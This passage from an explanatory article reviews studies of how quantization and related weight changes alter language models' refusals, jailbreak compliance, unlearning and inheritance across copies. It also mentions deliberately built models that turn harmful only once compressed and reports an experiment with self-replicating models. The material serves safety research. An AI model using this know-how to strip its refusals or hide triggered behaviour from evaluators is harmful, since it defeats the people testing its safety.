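|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.0004 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.0004 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0004 | 95% |

The copies differ by the same amount in every row. Picking the best of several copies after 100 tasks mostly rewards luck, which also limits how strongly selection could act on a difference of this size.

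A tester can use the same arithmetic to estimate the true spread among copies from their scores. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 tasks on each of many copies and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, or a variance of 0.000625. Subtracting the 0.00021 expected from chance leaves about 0.0004, so the true spread is about 2 points. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, chance alone would account for it.

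This calculation assumes that each copy is tested on its own random set of tasks. Repeating one fixed set averages out run-to-run noise, but it can't show whether a copy would do equally well on other tasks.

Some evidence suggests that quantization pushes models in a consistent direction. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured how 8-bit quantization changed the probabilities that popular models gave to 10,000 texts. It compared these changes between models using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average scores within the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families were between 0.91 and 0.98.

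That looks like a systematic effect rather than noise, but rounding may not be the only cause. The 8-bit changes were nearly as large as the 4-bit ones and slightly larger than the typical change from fine-tuning, which is surprising because 8-bit rounding usually has little effect. Some other difference in how the original and quantized models ran could have produced part of the shared pattern.

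### How many tasks a comparison needs

Small differences take a surprising number of tasks to detect. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a real difference. If two copies have success rates a and b and each gets its own random tasks, the number of tasks per copy is roughly

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where 7.85 comes from those two choices. To tell 71% from 69%, each copy needs about 8,200 tasks. A fall from 80% to 68% takes only about 206, because the required number depends on the square of the difference. A few hundred prompts can therefore reveal a large drop in, say, refusals, but not a drop of two points.

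Two copies are much easier to compare when both are given the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which copy is better, so a tester can look only at the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If the copies are equally good, each should succeed on about half of these. This is McNemar's test, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a version of it for catching small losses of accuracy in compressed models.

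Suppose the original and a copy differ on 8% of tasks, with 5% lost and 3% gained. The copy is two points worse, as in the first example, but detecting the loss now takes only 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.02², or about 1,600 tasks. A loss of a given size takes fewer tasks to detect when the copy and the original differ on fewer of them.

Many published tests are much smaller than this. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between quantized and full-precision models routinely use too few questions. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested models using software tools in Polish on 67 tasks. When a 7-billion-weight model went from 8 bits to 4, it failed four tasks it had passed before and passed eight it had failed. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so 67 tasks were too few to tell whether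 the 4-bit copy was better, worse or the same. They were enough to show that the 2-bit copy was worse than the 8-bit one, because it lost 21 tasks and gained one, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries.

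## Testing whether a compressed copy still refuses and behaves safely

To test whether a compressed copy still refuses harmful requests, researchers send the same requests to the copy and the original and count how many each declines. They can search the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot help", have another AI model judge whether each answer gave the user what they asked for, or have people read the answers. Counting is the difficult part, because the counts from these methods sometimes differ by more than compression changes the number of refusals.

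### Refusals can fall while quality holds

People who compress a model usually check that it still writes and reasons well, and if it does, they may skip the safety tests. In June 2026, Kadadekar tested this shortcut on six open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. The formats were seven levels of GGUF, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, plus 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. A few combinations were missing, leaving 51 pairs of model and format.

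Each copy answered 735 prompts that tested quality, on tasks including summarization, question answering and coding, and 468 that tested safety. Some of the safety prompts were plainly harmful requests, and others were jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The rest tested truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine copies qualified, and a tenth narrowly missed because its quality fell slightly too far. Quality in this table is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer.

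| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
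| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The study included only eleven AWQ or GPTQ files, but they account for seven of the nine hidden dangers. Two of the other four, made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

Every change in the last column is a whole multiple of 1/220, which implies that each refusal rate comes from 220 prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 4.8 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 12 points and is far too small to explain a fall of 60.

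Most GGUF files did much better. This table gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, that an AI judge found for any model in each format:

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 |

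Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest setting with no rejected copies, because one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the study's full set of checks. But Q4_K_M's largest change was 3 points, compared with 57 for AWQ. Both use between 4 and 5 bits per weight, so bit width alone can't explain the difference.

Some of the lost refusals might come from the software rather than from rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ files in two other programs, which may have assembled the prompts differently, as happened when vLLM first ran Kimi K2. Running the 16-bit original in every program would separate the two causes.

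Kadadekar also checked whether changes in quality tracked changes in safety across each model's formats. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model had at most nine formats and the correlations are therefore noisy. If quality and safety were unrelated, a pairing's correlations would have the same sign in all six models only about 3% of the time. The result supports Kadadekar's modest conclusion that good quality scores can't replace a safety test, but it doesn't show that safety tends to fall as quality rises.

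In the study, Google's Gemma 3 12B labelled all the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them. The two models agreed on 89.9% of the relabelled answers, and none of the ten copies in the first table changed category. No person checked the labels, so any errors the models shared could have gone unnoticed.

### Counting refusals by their wording

The drops in refusal rate in the first table can't be based on the AI judge, because the largest is 68 points and the largest drop the judge found was 57. They probably come from the study's other measure, a search for refusal phrases. For one copy of Mistral 7B, the two measures gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

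A phrase search misses refusals with unusual wording, and it counts an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps anyway. Missed refusals matter here because compression changed how the models worded their refusals. An original model tends to open most of its refusals in the same few ways. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share with a unique opening rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The phrase search may therefore have exaggerated the falls in refusals by missing some real ones. But the judge also found changes of more than 50 points, so wording alone doesn't explain the largest changes.

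Kadadekar turned these changes in wording into a quick screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It uses four features of a model's refusals: the share with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. To compute the index, Kadadekar rescales the change in each feature between original and copy to run from 0 to 1 across the study, weights it by how closely that feature tracked lost refusals, and adds up the results. A copy that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk.

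This put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in the low-risk group and sent all ten copies in the first table for full testing. Kadadekar then left out one copy at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and got the same result.

A perfect score on ten cases is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The screen's features and cut-offs were also chosen using the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on new ones. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten. Kadadekar says that the screen should be recalibrated for other models or languages, and that a low score doesn't certify a copy as safe. The screen also saves less work than one might hope, because calculating the index requires someone to send harmful prompts and collect the refusals, which they could simply count instead.

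### What 300 prompts can show

Smaller changes are harder to tell from chance. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B at 16 bits and in three compressed formats. It used 300 prompts from each of four sets, and another AI model judged the answers.

| Share of prompts (%) | 16-bit original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with a deceptive request | 42.67 | 47.00 | 45.33 | 53.67 |
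| Complied with an unsafe request | 14.67 | 13.33 | 11.00 | 19.00 |
| Followed detailed, harmless instructions | 83.33 | 80.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
| Satisfied an ordinary user's request | 66.00 | 62.67 | 62.33 | 57.67 |

INT4, a plain 4-bit rounding, raised compliance with deceptive requests by 11 percentage points and with unsafe requests by 4.33. AWQ, also at 4 bits, lowered compliance with unsafe requests by 3.67. The paper gives no error margins, but the number of prompts, 300, allows a rough estimate. The standard error of the difference between two rates a and b is about √([a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / 300).

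For deceptive requests under INT4, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the rise of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. For unsafe requests, the rise under INT4 is 1.4 standard errors and the fall under AWQ is 1.3. Chance would produce differences that large more than 15% of the time, so neither result is convincing by itself.

This treats the answers as separate samples, although every copy got the same prompts, so McNemar's test would be more sensitive. INT4 complied with 57 unsafe requests and the original with 44. That difference of 13 would be significant at the usual 5% level if no more than 43 answers had switched in either direction, but the paper gives only the totals, not the number of switches. The difference for deceptive requests was 33, which would be significant even if 280 of the 300 answers had switched.

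The deception result is therefore the strongest of the three, but it is also the largest of twelve comparisons, so it is more likely to look impressive by chance than a single comparison would be. A second measurement makes the INT4 rise in unsafe answers more believable. With a different judge and 426 prompts from the same set of unsafe requests, compliance rose from 35.92% to 44.13%, or about 2.5 standard errors. But the original model's rate was 14.67% in one test and 35.92% in the other, so the test method affected the rate more than compression did.

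### When a broken answer counts as a harmful one

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 450 unsafe requests. INT4 raised compliance from 56.67% to 77.56%, but this may overstate the loss of safety because 42% of the INT4 answers were incoherent, compared with 3.11% of the original's. An answer counted as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. For example, when asked for an insult, the compressed model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating".

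Only 58% of the INT4 answers were coherent, so at most 58% could have been both coherent and compliant. At least 53.6% of the original model's answers were both, which is the share left if every incoherent answer was also compliant. Coherent compliance therefore rose by at most about 4 points and may have fallen by as much as 21. The rest of the apparent rise is broken text that the judge didn't classify as a refusal. Some of that text might still be harmful, since a model can output dangerous information before it starts repeating itself.

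*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text after quantization with SmoothQuant. Two automatic classifiers still scored the model as harmful on 100% of prompts. The researchers noticed the problem and left that copy out of their later analysis.

Giving broken answers their own label can avoid this mistake. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists sort answers into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 2-bit method called QuIP# raised errors from 0.69% to 6.28% and unsafe answers from 7.36% to 13.45%, so the model became less safe as well as less coherent.

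### Why the studies disagree

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four compression methods on two models, using 1,067 provocative questions. An AI judge, which agreed with the linguists 92% of the time, gave these shares of safe answers:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
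| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a ranking of methods from one model may not apply to another. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was about as safe as AWQ at 4 bits.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Q-resafe* that every quantization method they tried made models less safe. They tested two older models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. In a like-for-like comparison at a temperature of 0.95, AWQ raised Llama's rate from 29.8% to 37.1% at 4 bits and to 35.5% at 8 bits. Gemma's rate rose from 9.4% to about 15% at both bit widths.

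In a test that varies the sampling settings to draw out harmful answers, Llama at one setting scored 25.1% before compression and 42.4% after, a large rise of 17 points. The paper also gives a figure of 0.3% before compression, but that comes from ordinary prompting, so comparing it with 42.4% exaggerates the effect of compression.

Chen and colleagues' models became less safe with fewer bits. In another of their tests, AWQ copies of Llama 2 had attack success rates of 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. In most studies, very heavy compression makes models less safe, and researchers disagree mostly about the effect of 4-bit compression.

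Al Hakim and colleagues found mostly small changes in English. On one set of harmful prompts, no working copy's attack success rate moved by more than 2.7 points. Results were worse in other languages. A GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 7B gave almost the same share of safe answers as the original in English, but the share fell from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. An English-only test would have missed this drop. Part of it could again be nonsense, because the test labelled invalid answers separately and didn't count them as safe.

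Some studies found that compression improved some aspects of model safety. As Al Hakim and colleagues summarise them, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reported that heavy quantization left models more vulnerable, while moderate quantization could help them resist jailbreaks. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that quantized models were better at resisting jailbreaks carried over from other models but worse at resisting direct attacks. Hong and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits or more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites the same work to support the claim that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

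Pruning shows a similar pattern. In *Pruning for Protection* (2024), removing 10–30% of the weights with the Wanda pruning method made models refuse more jailbreak prompts. The average increase was 8.5% in the model that improved most, while Mistral 7B hardly changed. Heavier pruning made the models less safe. The paper argues that light pruning left the models' understanding of the requests intact but made them attend less to the jailbreak's cover story. Hong and colleagues compared pruning with quantization and found quantization generally safer.

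The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than compression does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested how often five models refused requests that violate medical ethics. Before compression, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than any change in precision produced. However, two of the models refused substantially less at 4 bits. One was Qwen2.5 7B, even though its score on a medical knowledge test fell by only 1.7%.

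### Each file has its own rounding error

The most careful of these experiments suggests why the results vary so much. Kaya (2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and wrote down the main predictions before collecting the data. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies to measure how much the results vary when compression does almost no damage.

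In one test, the 8-bit copies' labels differed from the originals' on 3–10% of prompts, even though the overall rates stayed within about one percentage point. A changed answer to a single harmful request is therefore poor evidence that compression has made a model less safe.

At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% after. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (5.7 points more, in an unplanned comparison), so it wasn't better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5 3B hardly changed on the same jailbreaks, but when the test supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the compressed copy continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, that rise was 19.4 points, with a wide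 uncertainty range of 6 to 33, and Kaya was the only labeller.

To find out whether any damage of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya built mirror-image models, models with the rounding errors shuffled among the weights, and models with random noise of the same size. A mirror-image model subtracts each rounding error (the rounded weight minus the original) from the original weight instead of adding it. In the earlier example, rounding 0.70, −0.21, 0.04 and −0.56 gave 0.70, −0.20, 0.00 and −0.60, so the errors are 0, 0.01, −0.04 and −0.04. Subtracting them gives 0.70, −0.22, 0.08 and −0.52, which is just as far from the original as the rounded version.

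| Change in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5 3B, opening supplied | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The mirror images shifted refusals in the opposite direction from the real copy, though neither result is significant by itself. The random versions' average shift was close to zero, but Llama's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. A 4-bit file can therefore shift refusals by several points in a direction that depends on its particular pattern of errors. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because Llama's three shuffled versions all shifted refusals in the same direction as the real copy, by about half as much on average.

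AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0), while MXFP4 barely changed Qwen (−0.7) and shifted Llama even further (−16.0). Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model, consistent with the small changes Kadadekar reported for that format.

The two studies disagree about AWQ and GPTQ, though. Kadadekar found that both methods lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by over 20 points, whereas in Kaya's test, AWQ made almost no difference and GPTQ reduced the model's compliance by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts, quantization software and ways of counting refusals, any of which could explain the disagreement. Two files labeled with the same model and method can evidently behave quite differently, so a test result applies only to the file tested, not to the format in general.

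According to Kaya, the results of other recent audits are just as mixed. Some found either little change at 4 bits or that some models refused more. These include *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which varied sampling temperature along with precision.

### How rounding could change refusals

One proposed mechanism is that rounding erases small changes made late in training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has learned most of what it knows, and the later training may change each weight only slightly. Suppose safety training moves a weight from −0.23 to −0.21, and the compressed file stores values in steps of 0.1. Both values round to −0.20, so the compressed weight is the same with or without the safety training.

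Not every weight loses its update this way. If training changes many weights by 0.02 each, about one in five will cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, but it now comes from a fifth of the weights and is mixed with a lot of rounding noise. Finding out whether the trained behaviour survives this requires experiments.

The best-known experiment concerns unlearning, or training a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, applied 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization to models trained with various unlearning methods. Models trained with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization.

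*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the test with more mixed results. Rounding can undo a small update, but it doesn't always. With the unlearning method SimNPO, a measure of retained knowledge rose from 0 to 71 after rounding. With RMU, all four measures fell, so the 4-bit copy had forgotten more than the unrounded model.

Unlearning isn't the same as learning to refuse, and the evidence on refusals only partly fits the explanation that compression mainly erases safety training. If that were so, compressed copies should consistently become less safe. Kadadekar's large falls in refusals fit this pattern, as does Kaya's Qwen model, but rounding made Kaya's Llama model refuse more.

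Another possible explanation is that rounding affects the parts of a model involved in safety more than the rest. In each layer examined, Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons (small computing units inside the model) whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ files, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too consistent to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in copies that had kept their refusals and copies that had lost them, so it can't explain why some became dangerous. Results from Chen and colleagues do give the idea some support. Keeping selected safety-related weights at 16 bits lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the original 29.8%.

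Researchers have also looked at the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. Kadadekar found this pattern almost unchanged in every compressed copy, including the dangerous ones. Kaya measured the pattern's strength before each answer and found that compression changed it in the expected way in both models whose behaviour had shifted, but it changed about as much in some copies whose behaviour hadn't.

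Near-ties probably play a part too. Kaya cites work by Qi and colleagues (2025) showing that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, so one changed token early on can change the whole reply. Kaya also cites a study by Razan and Shivam (2026), which found that compression broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. This helps explain why so many individual answers change, but it doesn't predict whether refusals will rise or fall overall.

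It is easier to predict which texts compressed models will handle badly. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on ordinary web text and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.82, so different methods tend to produce large errors on the same passages. Nobody has shown the same for refusals, and Kaya's results suggest that at least the direction of a shift varies with the method.

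Researchers have shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once compressed.

### Large current models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than today's leading models. Kadadekar warns against treating the results as evidence about models with 13 or 70 billion weights, or about the most advanced models.

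Quantization may do less harm to larger models. In Kadadekar's table, AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2's refusal rate by over 60 percentage points at 1 billion weights and by just over 20 at 3 billion, and they lowered Mistral's by 12 to 16 points at 7 billion. Likewise, INT4 made Qwen3 incoherent at 1.7 billion weights but not at 4 billion. These are only a handful of small models, so extending the trend to a model a hundred times larger would be a guess.

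The earlier studies that Kharinaev and colleagues reviewed tested compressed models with around 70 billion weights only on multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues gave a multiple-choice safety test to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version with its refusals deliberately removed, and both scored 73.9%. When the models wrote their own answers, 93% of the original model's answers were safe, compared with 63% of the modified version's.

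A developer that releases a large open model at 4 bits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, can run its safety tests on exactly those weights. The tests don't cover files that other people convert from the released weights. With closed models, only the company can compare a compressed copy with its original.

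## Which differences later copies inherit

When people make a new copy of a model, what they copy determines which differences pass on. Downloading a quantized file copies its rounding errors exactly. Server settings and run-to-run noise pass on only in particular circumstances:

| Difference | What passes it on | What leaves it behind |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or pruning in a stored file | Any copy of that file | Starting again from the original release |
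| A fault in a published chat template | Downloading the release | Downloading a corrected version |
| A server setting, such as a hidden prompt or an 8-bit cache | Reusing the configuration | Copying only the weights |
| A flipped bit in the loaded weights | Saving the weights from memory | Reloading the original file |
| Run-to-run noise | Training on the saved outputs | Discarding the outputs |

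### Do quantized files have descendants?

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and the site records this as a tag in the new model's metadata. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and used these tags to draw family trees. A child may be a fine-tuned or quantized version of its parent, a merger of several models, or an adapter (a small trained add-on).

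One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the original's 18 direct children, 13 are quantized and five are fine-tuned. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and both are fine-tuned.

The same pattern holds across the site. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400,000 documented relationships between models and found that 99.41% of quantized models had no children. They suggest the likely reason is that people who want to build on a model start from the version that performs best, which is usually the unquantized one.

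Both studies depend on what uploaders report, and uploaders name a parent for fewer than 30% of models. If somebody fine-tunes a quantized file but credits only the original release, the quantized file will appear to have no children. Models that companies keep private don't appear in the data. The true share of quantized models with children may therefore be higher than reported, but even if it were ten times higher, about 94% of quantized models would still have none.

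A file with no children can still be very popular, because neither study counts an ordinary download as a child. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself, partly because quantized versions are so popular. Errors in a quantized file can therefore reach many machines directly. They rarely build up over successive generations, because developers usually don't build further models from quantized files.

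Laufer and colleagues also measured how much related models resemble each other, which they call genetic similarity. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. This suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction. However, the comparison used only metadata and model cards, the documents that describe each model, so the "mutations" were changes such as a more permissive licence or a shorter list of languages. The analysis also left out quantized versions because other models are so rarely derived from them. It therefore can't show whether a lower refusal rate or a particular set of rounding errors passes from one model to the next.

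Comparing what models write comes closer to answering that question. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave each model 600 prompts from six standard test sets, converted its answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and used those numbers to build a family tree of 305 models. They designed this signature to stay nearly the same when a model changes slightly. That helps to identify a model's family, but it probably makes the method too insensitive to trace a rounding error within that family.

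### Fine-tuning a quantized file

A fine-tuned model is no longer a copy, but it can still carry the rounding errors of the copy it came from. Many people fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts their effect. The user can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding its adjustments to the weights and saving the result as a new file.

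If the adapter stays separate, the quantized weights underneath don't change. Merging it means rounding the adjusted weights back onto the 4-bit grid, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale-QLoRA* that even this can change the quantized weights very little. They trained an adapter on NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types, which raised accuracy from 49.2% to 93.0%. After they merged the adapter and rounded the weights again in the simplest way, accuracy fell to 55.6%.

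Rounding the fine-tuned weights had mostly restored the old ones. If fine-tuning moves a stored weight from −0.20 to −0.18 and the grid has steps of 0.1, rounding returns it to −0.20. Li and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks of weights and found that for 99.4% of them, the closest block the format could store was the one from before fine-tuning. The new file therefore kept the old rounding errors and lost most of the fine-tuning.

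The loss varied with the method and the model. Rounding with GPTQ kept about 94% of the improvement on the same task. On two much larger models in MXFP4, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the loss from simple rounding never exceeded 3.6 points.

Developers can avoid the loss with quantization-aware training of the adapter, and most of the parent's stored values still carry over. With one such method, only 7.4–8.0% of the bytes that hold the 4-bit values changed from parent to child. The paper's namesake method changes none of them, because it trains only the scales that multiply those values.

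Rounding can erase most of a small update even at 16 bits. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights, to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks. Their adapter changed the typical weight by only 1.5% of one 16-bit rounding step. When they merged it into the 16-bit release, the remaining change was 34% of the size of the trained one. In NVIDIA's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release it was 7%, and the parts stored in 4 bits didn't change at all. They then trained a new adapter with the rounding included and published the result, which is derived from the quantized release.

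These losses seem to conflict with *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026), which found that more than 99% of a fine-tuning change survived 4-bit quantization. The difference probably comes from where the weights started. Masud and Shefa fine-tuned a 16-bit model and then quantized it for the first time. Its weights were scattered between the 4-bit levels, so fine-tuning pushed some of them across a rounding boundary, which preserved the change on average. Weights already at those levels sit in the middle of their rounding ranges, so a small change pushes none of them across a boundary. Masud and Shefa also used a more lenient measure, counting only the part of the change that pointed in the original direction.

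Quantizing a fine-tuned model for the first time may preserve most of what the model learned in fine-tuning. But if the model was already quantized before fine-tuning, rounding it again on the same grid can erase what it learned and keep the errors from the first quantization.

### Training on a model's outputs

Developers also train models, called students, on text written by other models, called teachers. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so rounding errors in the teacher can reach the student only by changing the text. If a quantized teacher refuses fewer harmful requests, its text will contain fewer refusals, and a student that learns to imitate it will probably refuse less too.

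Later copies can inherit run-to-run noise in the same way. A chance change in an answer would have disappeared on the next run, but it becomes permanent once the answer is in a training set. A few odd answers among thousands should still make little difference.

Students can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which is called subliminal learning. Masud and Shefa told a teacher model to prefer pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained two students on 7,500 of these sequences, none containing the word "panda". When asked for their favourite animal, the students gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often moved towards the teacher's colour or a related one.

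It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links it to the use of adapters. The paper also reports that the random seed used to generate the teacher's text mattered much more than the seed used to train the student, so chance in the teacher's sampling can affect how much of a trait the student inherits.

In both the panda experiment and the LoRA study, the researchers gave the teacher its trait with a direct instruction. Neither study tested whether a student would also inherit a shift caused by rounding. It might not, because the shift could be much weaker or the student could start from a different model.

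A model trained on its parent's outputs also loses much of the parent's ability. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small Alibaba model, to teach a blank model of the same design. The parent generated the training text, and the child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every next token. After about 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered only around a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. It did better on facts that the parent most confidently predicted. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, but measured only the first.

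### Models that copy and mutate their own weights

Copying a weight file is easy and exact, and Hintze argues that the exactness prevents evolution. If people only download existing versions of a model, no new versions appear, and if one version crowds out the others, selection has no differences left to act on. Exact copying preserves that version's faults but doesn't make them worse.

Hintze tested what happens when models mutate their weights as they copy themselves. The models were tiny, with 10,761 weights each. Each model output a short program that loaded the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the model's child. The program also contained a table of instructions for a simple game, in which a player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The first model's table handled 40 of the game's 80 trials correctly.

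Each population had 100 models. A model's chance of becoming a parent grew by 20% with each extra correct trial in its table, so a model with 48 correct trials was about 4.3 times as likely as the original to become a parent. A model whose program failed to run had no children. Hintze tried four mutation rates, from 3 to 100 changes per million weights, and ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations.

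Average accuracy rose from 50% to only 57–60%, whatever the mutation rate. In another of Hintze's experiments, a single line of models found a perfect table in 107 steps, but the mutations in that experiment fell mainly on the table. When mutations could fall anywhere in the weights, many broke the copying program, which took up about 70% of the output. At the highest mutation rate, harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them, and most populations died out.

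Twelve populations at that rate survived because an error turned mutation off. Their models had begun to write the stray characters "#0" in the middle of the line that mutates the weights. Python ignores anything after a "#", so the program now copied the weights exactly. Models with this error took over because none of their children carried a new fatal mutation, and their populations then stopped evolving. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which any child identical to its parent could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

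Unlike Hintze's models, an ordinary checkpoint copies just as well when it is badly damaged, because a computer copies the file whatever its weights are. Damage stops a file from spreading only if people notice it and choose something else. The experiment therefore doesn't predict that downloaded models will die out from copying errors, but it does show that random changes to weights are a poor way to improve a model, even under strong selection.

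Random changes can help a group of models in other circumstances. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, a group of simple prediction models accumulated deliberate mutations, and after about 80% of changes in the task, the best model was in that group. The mutations made each model worse on average. They helped the group only because the task kept changing and the method gave more weight to models that had recently done well.

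### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for rounding

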